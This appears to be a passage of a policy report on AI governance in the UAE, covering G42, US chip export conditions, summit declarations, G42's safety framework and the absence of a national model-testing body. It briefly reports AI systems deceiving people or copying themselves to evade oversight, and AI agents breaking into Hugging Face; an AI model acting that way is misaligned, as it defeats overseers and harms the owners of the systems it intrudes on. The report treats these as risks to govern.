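Contrary to the summary, Abu Dhabi applies AI at least as ambitiously as Dubai does. Under its digital strategy for 2025 to 2027, it aims to become the world's first "fully AI-native government" by 2027, with a budget of 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) and plans for more than 200 AI systems. Its TAMM app already puts services from many departments in one place, which is much of what Dubai wants its City AI Agent to do. AIATC's newest members include Ahmed Al Kuttab, who heads the department in charge of this work.

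Dubai also has companies that build AI, such as CAMB.AI, which makes its own speech and translation models there. Most of the roughly 800 AI companies the government has counted probably build products on other people's models, but that is true of AI companies nearly everywhere.

Abu Dhabi pays for large models and data centres and also uses AI in its government, while Dubai mostly uses AI in its government. "Pays for" is more accurate than "builds" because the first version of Jais was trained on a supercomputer in California, and K2 Think started from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba.

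### The agreement between the DFF and MBZUAI

The Abu Dhabi newspaper Al Ittihad (2026) reported on November 21, 2026, that the DFF and MBZUAI had signed a three-year agreement on joint projects in AI, robotics and emerging technologies. TradeArabia's *DFF, MBZUAI sign collaboration agreement* (2026) also names both as parties. The agreement is the most direct formal link between the centre's parent and Abu Dhabi's AI institutions.

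The centre is therefore not a party to the MBZUAI agreement, although it could still take part. Its director, Saeed Al Falasi, signed an earlier memorandum between the DFF and the University of Birmingham Dubai, according to Dubai Future Foundation. The DFF also joined a trade project with a South African AI association "through" the centre, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai joins South Africa, Europe to launch global AI trade & investment*. The headline on the MBZUAI agreement is about smarter and more efficient robots, which suggests a bigger role for Dubai Future Labs, the DFF's robotics laboratory.

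MBZUAI has closer practical ties with the federal government. In May 2026 it agreed to train federal staff in agentic AI (MBZUAI, 2026), so an Abu Dhabi university is now preparing officials for a plan that Dubai's ruler launched. In January it agreed with the World Economic Forum to host a centre on AI, whose work will include "advancing governance frameworks", according to Dubai Media Office's *MBZUAI, WEF announce cooperation agreement to establish Abu Dhabi Centre*. The centre will also help design and pilot projects on AI research, governance and adoption, according to MBZUAI (2026). Al Gergawi attended both signings. Dubai and federal officials will hear about Abu Dhabi's research earlier because of these agreements, though neither gives one government power over another.

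### Chips and the American conditions

US export controls are the strongest outside constraint on G42. American companies design most of the chips that train advanced AI, and since 2023 exporters have needed a US licence to send the best ones to the UAE. US officials mainly fear that the Chinese military will get the chips or remote access to them.

Microsoft's investment in 2024 came with conditions meant to address that fear. The two companies signed a binding agreement, worked out with both governments, on security, export controls and the responsible use of AI. G42 also agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. By November 2025, Microsoft had said it held US licences to ship the equivalent of more than 80,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to the UAE. Those chips are for Microsoft's own data centres, so the licences didn't give G42 unrestricted use of them.

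The 2025 campus deal added government-level conditions. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, prevent the diversion of US technology, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. American companies are to run much of the campus. OpenAI's part in Stargate UAE follows this pattern, with G42 as builder and landlord.

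In November 2025, the US Commerce Department gave G42 its own approval to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements. With cooling, that many chips would use very roughly 100 megawatts, or about 2% of the campus's planned capacity. Filling the rest would take many more chips, and Washington can delay or refuse each new batch as long as the licensing system lasts. Because G42's main business is increasingly data centres, this power is a stronger check on the company than anything in UAE law.

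The conditions, however, have the narrow purpose of protecting American technology from China. They don't require G42 to show that a model it trains is safe.

### China and surveillance

G42 used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and invested in Chinese technology companies. In January 2024 the chairman of a US congressional committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42, alleging that Peng Xiao had ties to companies that support the Chinese military. G42 rejected the allegations. It had already said that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the US and China. In February it said it had sold its Chinese investments, including a stake in TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

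These replies are substantial, and Microsoft and two US administrations evidently found them good enough to go ahead. They cannot establish what G42 shared with Chinese partners before 2024. K2 Think's Alibaba origins matter less than they might seem to, because anyone can download the Alibaba model it is built on, and downloading it gives Alibaba no access to G42's systems.

The surveillance worry concerns the UAE's own government. In December 2019 The New York Times reported that US officials believed ToTok, a popular messaging app, was a spying tool for the UAE. Company records linked the app to G42. Apple and Google removed it from their stores, while one of its creators denied that it spied on anyone. The American conditions do little to address this worry because they are mainly meant to keep chips and data away from China, while a resident of Abu Dhabi may be more worried about surveillance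 by the government there.

### Drones and data centres

In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. The data centres were not G42's, but the attack showed that a computing cluster worth billions of dollars is a large, fixed target.

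The UAE government condemned Iran's attacks and relied on its air defences, which stopped most of the drones and missiles. It did not slow its plans for AI. The federal plan for AI agents came a month later and will make working data centres even more necessary.

### G42 trains a frontier model

Suppose G42 trains a frontier model on its Abu Dhabi campus, and a researcher warns that the model may help people make biological weapons. Who could require a safety test before G42 releases it?

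No UAE body seems to already have the power to require testing at G42. Federal laws generally apply in every emirate, as the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) explains, so a federal law on testing could apply to G42. The new Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data could draft one. Until such a law exists, the authority can ask for a test but probably can't require one.

AIATC is better placed, since it makes AI policy for the emirate where G42 is based. It could adopt a policy requiring companies to test their largest models, and G42 would be unlikely to ignore it. But Sheikh Tahnoon would then be setting rules for a company he chairs, and its chief executive also sits on the council. The fastest route would be for Sheikh Tahnoon to order the tests as G42's chairman, or for the President, as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, to issue a law, but either would depend on one man's wishes. G42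 has also published a safety framework, but it is a voluntary commitment.

MBZUAI could carry out the test because its founding law lets it advise any organisation, but it has built models with G42 and so would not be independent. The US government could delay the next shipment of chips, but it designed its licences to stop diversion to China and would have to use them beyond that purpose.

The Dubai centre could do almost nothing before the release. If a Dubai department later wanted to use the model, the centre could warn the chief AI officers about it. It could also withhold the Dubai AI Seal from G42, though G42 would probably get an S rating under the published criteria.

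## The UAE's international positions on AI safety

Only the federal government can commit the UAE to anything abroad, and it has agreed to quite a lot on AI safety, at least on paper. How much that is worth depends on the kind of promise:

- A declaration is a political text that governments sign. It sets goals, and no court enforces it.
- A company commitment is a developer's promise about its own models. If the developer breaks it, usually only its reputation suffers.
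- A testing institution employs people who run a model to find out, for example, whether it would help someone make a weapon.

The UAE has signed several declarations, and two of its AI developers have made commitments, but the country doesn't appear to have a public institution that tests models.

### Four summits

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023, and the UAE joined a text at each one.

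| Text | UAE | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union accepted that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records their agreement to study the risks together and to develop safety tests and "relevant public sector capability", but sets no deadlines.

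The Seoul Ministerial Statement is the most demanding text that the UAE has joined. The ministers recognised their role in managing the risks of frontier models in their own countries, and in promoting "credible external evaluations" of models developed there that could pose severe risks. As examples, they cited models that could help non-state groups get chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They also planned to develop proposals before the Paris summit for the thresholds at which such risks become severe. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both this statement and the leaders' declaration. The UAE is not included in the leaders' declaration, but this does not necessarily mean that it refused to sign, since the declaration covers only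 the ten countries and the EU whose leaders took part.

The Paris statement contains no thresholds. Its signatories praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but focused mostly on access, jobs and energy (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The United States and Britain declined to sign, and the American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation (DW, 2025). Both countries signed the New Delhi declaration, perhaps because it requires so little. On security, its signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of a shared, non-binding collection of testing tools (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026).

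The UAE is one of only 19 countries that joined a text at all four summits, according to the published lists. That count includes New Zealand, which joined the Bletchley text a year late. The UAE is therefore a reliable participant, but it signed both the strongest and the weakest of these texts, so its signatures are little evidence of what it wants.

### What G42 and the Falcon developers promised

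At Seoul, 16 companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including two from Abu Dhabi, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models. Each signatory promised to publish a framework for measuring severe risks and to decide which risks would be intolerable. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each also promised that, in extreme cases, it would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't bring a risk below its own threshold. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit.

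G42 wrote its framework with help from two nonprofits, SaferAI and METR, and published it in February 2025, the month of that summit. In its summary of the framework, the company sets thresholds for two dangers, automated cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and lists autonomous operation and manipulation only as "potential future additions". G42 says it will strengthen its safeguards as a model becomes riskier, using four levels of protection against misuse and four levels of security against theft. At the second level of protection against misuse, for example, it monitors use in real time and filters prompts. At the third, it attacks its own model to find weaknesses and releases it in stages.

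Decisions under G42's framework fall to its Frontier AI Governance Board. The four members named by the newspaper Aletihad all work for G42: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The company promised internal audits, a yearly external review and a transparency report, and these are the only parts of the framework that would let outsiders check the board's decisions.

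It isn't clear whether G42 has followed the framework. The first yearly review was due by early 2026, but G42's page presents the reviews and reports as plans and gives no results. The company may not have had to make a hard decision yet, because the models it has released were well short of the frontier. But it promised to test models throughout their development, so it should have some results to publish, even if they are unremarkable.

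In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed the Technology Innovation Institute among the signatories that had not published a framework. The delay matters more for the institute than for most companies because it gives its Falcon models away. It can't take a model back once people have downloaded it, so any safety test has to come before release.

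### No institute to do the testing

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models or research how to test them. At Seoul, the ten countries and the EU that signed the leaders' declaration also agreed to build an international network of these institutes, according to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The UAE did not sign the statement and was not a founding member when the network started work in November 2024. It doesn't seem to have joined since. It could have asked to join without signing, since Kenya hadn't signed either and was a founding member.

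The UAE could staff an AI safety institute if it wanted one, since the university MBZUAI already has researchers who test language models. At Seoul, the UAE joined other governments in planning to share test data and safety testing guidelines through their institutes "or other relevant institutions". The UAE could carry out that plan more easily if it named the institution responsible.

### The written policy, and who speaks for the country

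The UAE set out its foreign policy on AI in a short document dated September 2024, which the Cabinet approved that October. The office of Omran Sharaf, the assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, drafted the document jointly with Al Olama's office, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE’s stance on AI Policy to reinfore its global leadership* (2024).

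Two of the five points in the UAE government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024) would have real consequences if other states adopted them. The UAE wants "checkpoints within AI tools" that let governments verify compliance with ethical standards. It also wants international rules that hold countries accountable for AI tools "intended to harm or destabilize nations". The ministry's press release describes the same rules as covering tools that "could" cause harm, which might extend them from tools such as cyberweapons to almost any frontier model, including one from G42. The policy's own, narrower wording is the better guide.

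The part on safety is four sentences long. Its evidence of the country's commitment is membership of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a set of countries that support the G7's voluntary guidelines for AI developers, and the creation of the UAE Cybersecurity Council. A cybersecurity council protects networks from attack, which is useful but different from testing whether a model would help someone grow a pathogen. The part on innovation is much more specific, naming companies, investors and research centres. It mentions the Dubai Future Foundation but not the Dubai centre.

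The UAE sends different officials to international AI meetings. The minister of foreign trade, Thani Al Zeyoudi, attended the meeting in New York that launched the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Aletihad's *UAE champions responsible, inclusive AI governance during landmark AI Global Dialogue* (2025). Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, took part in the New Delhi summit. The President sent Al Olama to the first full session of the UN dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026.

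### Effects instead of models

In Geneva, Al Olama urged other countries to move from regulating technology to governing its impact and results, and to focus less on models and more on the whole systems around them. Al Bayan reported that he cited the federal plan for AI agents as an example of the UAE's approach. *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN* (Combs, 2026) reports that he also argued the world could avoid "tyrannical" AI by giving many people access to the technology and spreading its infrastructure.

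There are good reasons to regulate AI by its uses and effects. The same model can be used to draft a letter or to refuse a widow income support, and a rule about the model alone would treat both uses the same way. Most countries will never train a frontier model, but all of them can regulate how their hospitals and banks use one. Rules about effects also last longer than rules about a particular design, which may be out of date within a year.

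Governing AI by its effects works badly when the first bad effect is a catastrophe. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, it is too late to govern the results. The Seoul ministers, including the UAE's, therefore wanted to identify dangerous capabilities and put safeguards in place beforehand. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported that a UN scientific panel warned, on the day the dialogue opened, that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities. Governing effects is sensible for a chatbot that answers questions about building permits, but it can't replace testing the most capable models before their release.

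### Should AI slow down?

Al Olama was blunter in an October interview with CNBC, describing the UAE's attitude as "cautious optimism" and saying the global debate had become dangerously pessimistic. He said the UAE would not ask companies to stop, because holding back innovation was the wrong way to deal with AI. Asked about recent leaks and break-ins involving AI labs, he said people greatly exaggerated what AI systems could do. He admitted there were risks but ruled out the darkest scenarios.

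His best point, as Al Bayan summarised it, was that AI companies call themselves "labs", which makes them sound like charities working for the public good, when they exist to make money. He argued that the debate should therefore be more about holding them accountable and less about whether the technology is dangerous.

Some of the people who run those companies disagree with him about the pace. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out Amodei's plan. He is worried about AI that helps to build its own successors, and he wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model begins that work. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing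 and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, so asking companies to stop, which Al Olama rejects, would go further than Amodei's proposal.

Amodei's and Al Olama's positions are closer than they sound, since risk assessments and outside testing are ways of holding companies accountable. The two men differ mainly over timing, in that Amodei wants governments to be able to act before harm occurs, while Al Olama talks mostly about responsibility and rules that don't restrict.

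Both sides also have interests to protect, though that doesn't make either argument wrong. A slower race could help the companies already in front, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The UAE is building one of the world's largest AI campuses and would lose money if demand for computing grew more slowly. Al Olama's claim that the dangers are exaggerated is his weakest, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, as METR documented in August. And if accountability is the answer, the UAE could start by improving its own, since no agency there seems able to make G42 test a model.

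### Autonomous weapons

Al Olama does want rules on AI weapons in advance. In mid-October he said that the major powers must agree on how to regulate AI in destructive systems, according to Christou's *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms* (2026). A month later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged delegates from more than 120 countries in Geneva to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026).

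Al Olama's appeal is consistent with Guterres's, but it places the responsibility on the major powers. The appeal would be more persuasive if the UAE said which limits it would accept itself, since its state-owned arms company EDGE sells drones and other autonomous systems.

His reasoning also undercuts what he said in Geneva in July. If a weapon can do so much damage that countries should agree on limits before anyone uses it, they should do the same for a model that could help make one.

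### Can the UAE mediate?

Emirati officials like to present the country as a mediator. In its written policy, the UAE promises to bring together different views on "pressing AI matters", and it has some of what a mediator needs. It has money, it joined the Paris statement with China when the United States refused, and it has brokered many prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine.

The claim is weak, though, for mediation between the United States and China on AI. G42 sold its Chinese investments and depends on American licences for its chips. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, has promised "deeper ties to American companies, deeper investment in American technology". A mediator need not be neutral, but the Chinese government would have little reason to discuss its most sensitive AI work through a country whose data centres are subject to American conditions. The United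 States and China also joined the same texts at Bletchley and in New Delhi without Emirati help. There is no obvious example of the UAE brokering an AI agreement between them.

The UAE is more convincing as a partner for developing countries. Many of them care less about frontier risk than about getting computing power and investment, which the UAE can provide. That was also the theme of Al Olama's speech in Geneva. But as a supplier, the UAE has its own commercial interests, so a developing country might reasonably want a different adviser on whether the product is safe.

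### What the Dubai centre does abroad

The centre's international work is mostly about business. In 2025 it became the Middle East launch partner of a hub that connects African AI startups with investors and new markets. The Dubai Media Office announcement mentions "responsible AI development" once, in a list of the hub's aims, and describes no safety work.

The Centre's events bring many foreign experts and companies to Dubai. At the AI Retreat in April 2025, which drew more than 150 officials and experts, Al Olama said the UAE was focused on speeding up AI and would not get caught in the debate over regulation and innovation, according to Economy Middle East's *Dubai AI Week*. Guests could discuss safety there, but it was not the purpose of the meeting.

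The Dubai AI Seal is the centre's easiest idea for other governments to adopt. Frontier Enterprise's *AI as national policy* describes it as a way to keep regulation from limiting innovation. But the Seal doesn't require a company's products to be tested, so a government that copied it to improve safety would have to add a test.

### Kenya asks about Falcon

Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants to use a Falcon model to build an assistant for rural clinics, and asks the UAE for evidence that the model is safe.

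The letter would go to the federal government, probably to Sharaf's office or Al Olama's. Kenya could point out that both countries joined the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which includes a passage on external evaluations. But that passage covers frontier models that could pose severe risks, and Falcon probably isn't one. Kenya couldn't enforce the passage even if it applied.

The Technology Innovation Institute could send its own test results. But without a published framework, Kenya could not tell which tests the institute had promised to run or what result would have stopped the release. The UAE has no public testing body that could make up for the missing framework. The Dubai centre could introduce Kenya to companies that build on Falcon and check whether those companies hold the Seal.

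Kenya's best option is to have someone else test the model. Falcon is free to download, so Kenya could ask another member of the safety network for help without the UAE's permission. Kenya would still have to test the finished assistant in Swahili, with Kenyan nurses, because a model that gives good medical answers in English can give bad ones in another language.
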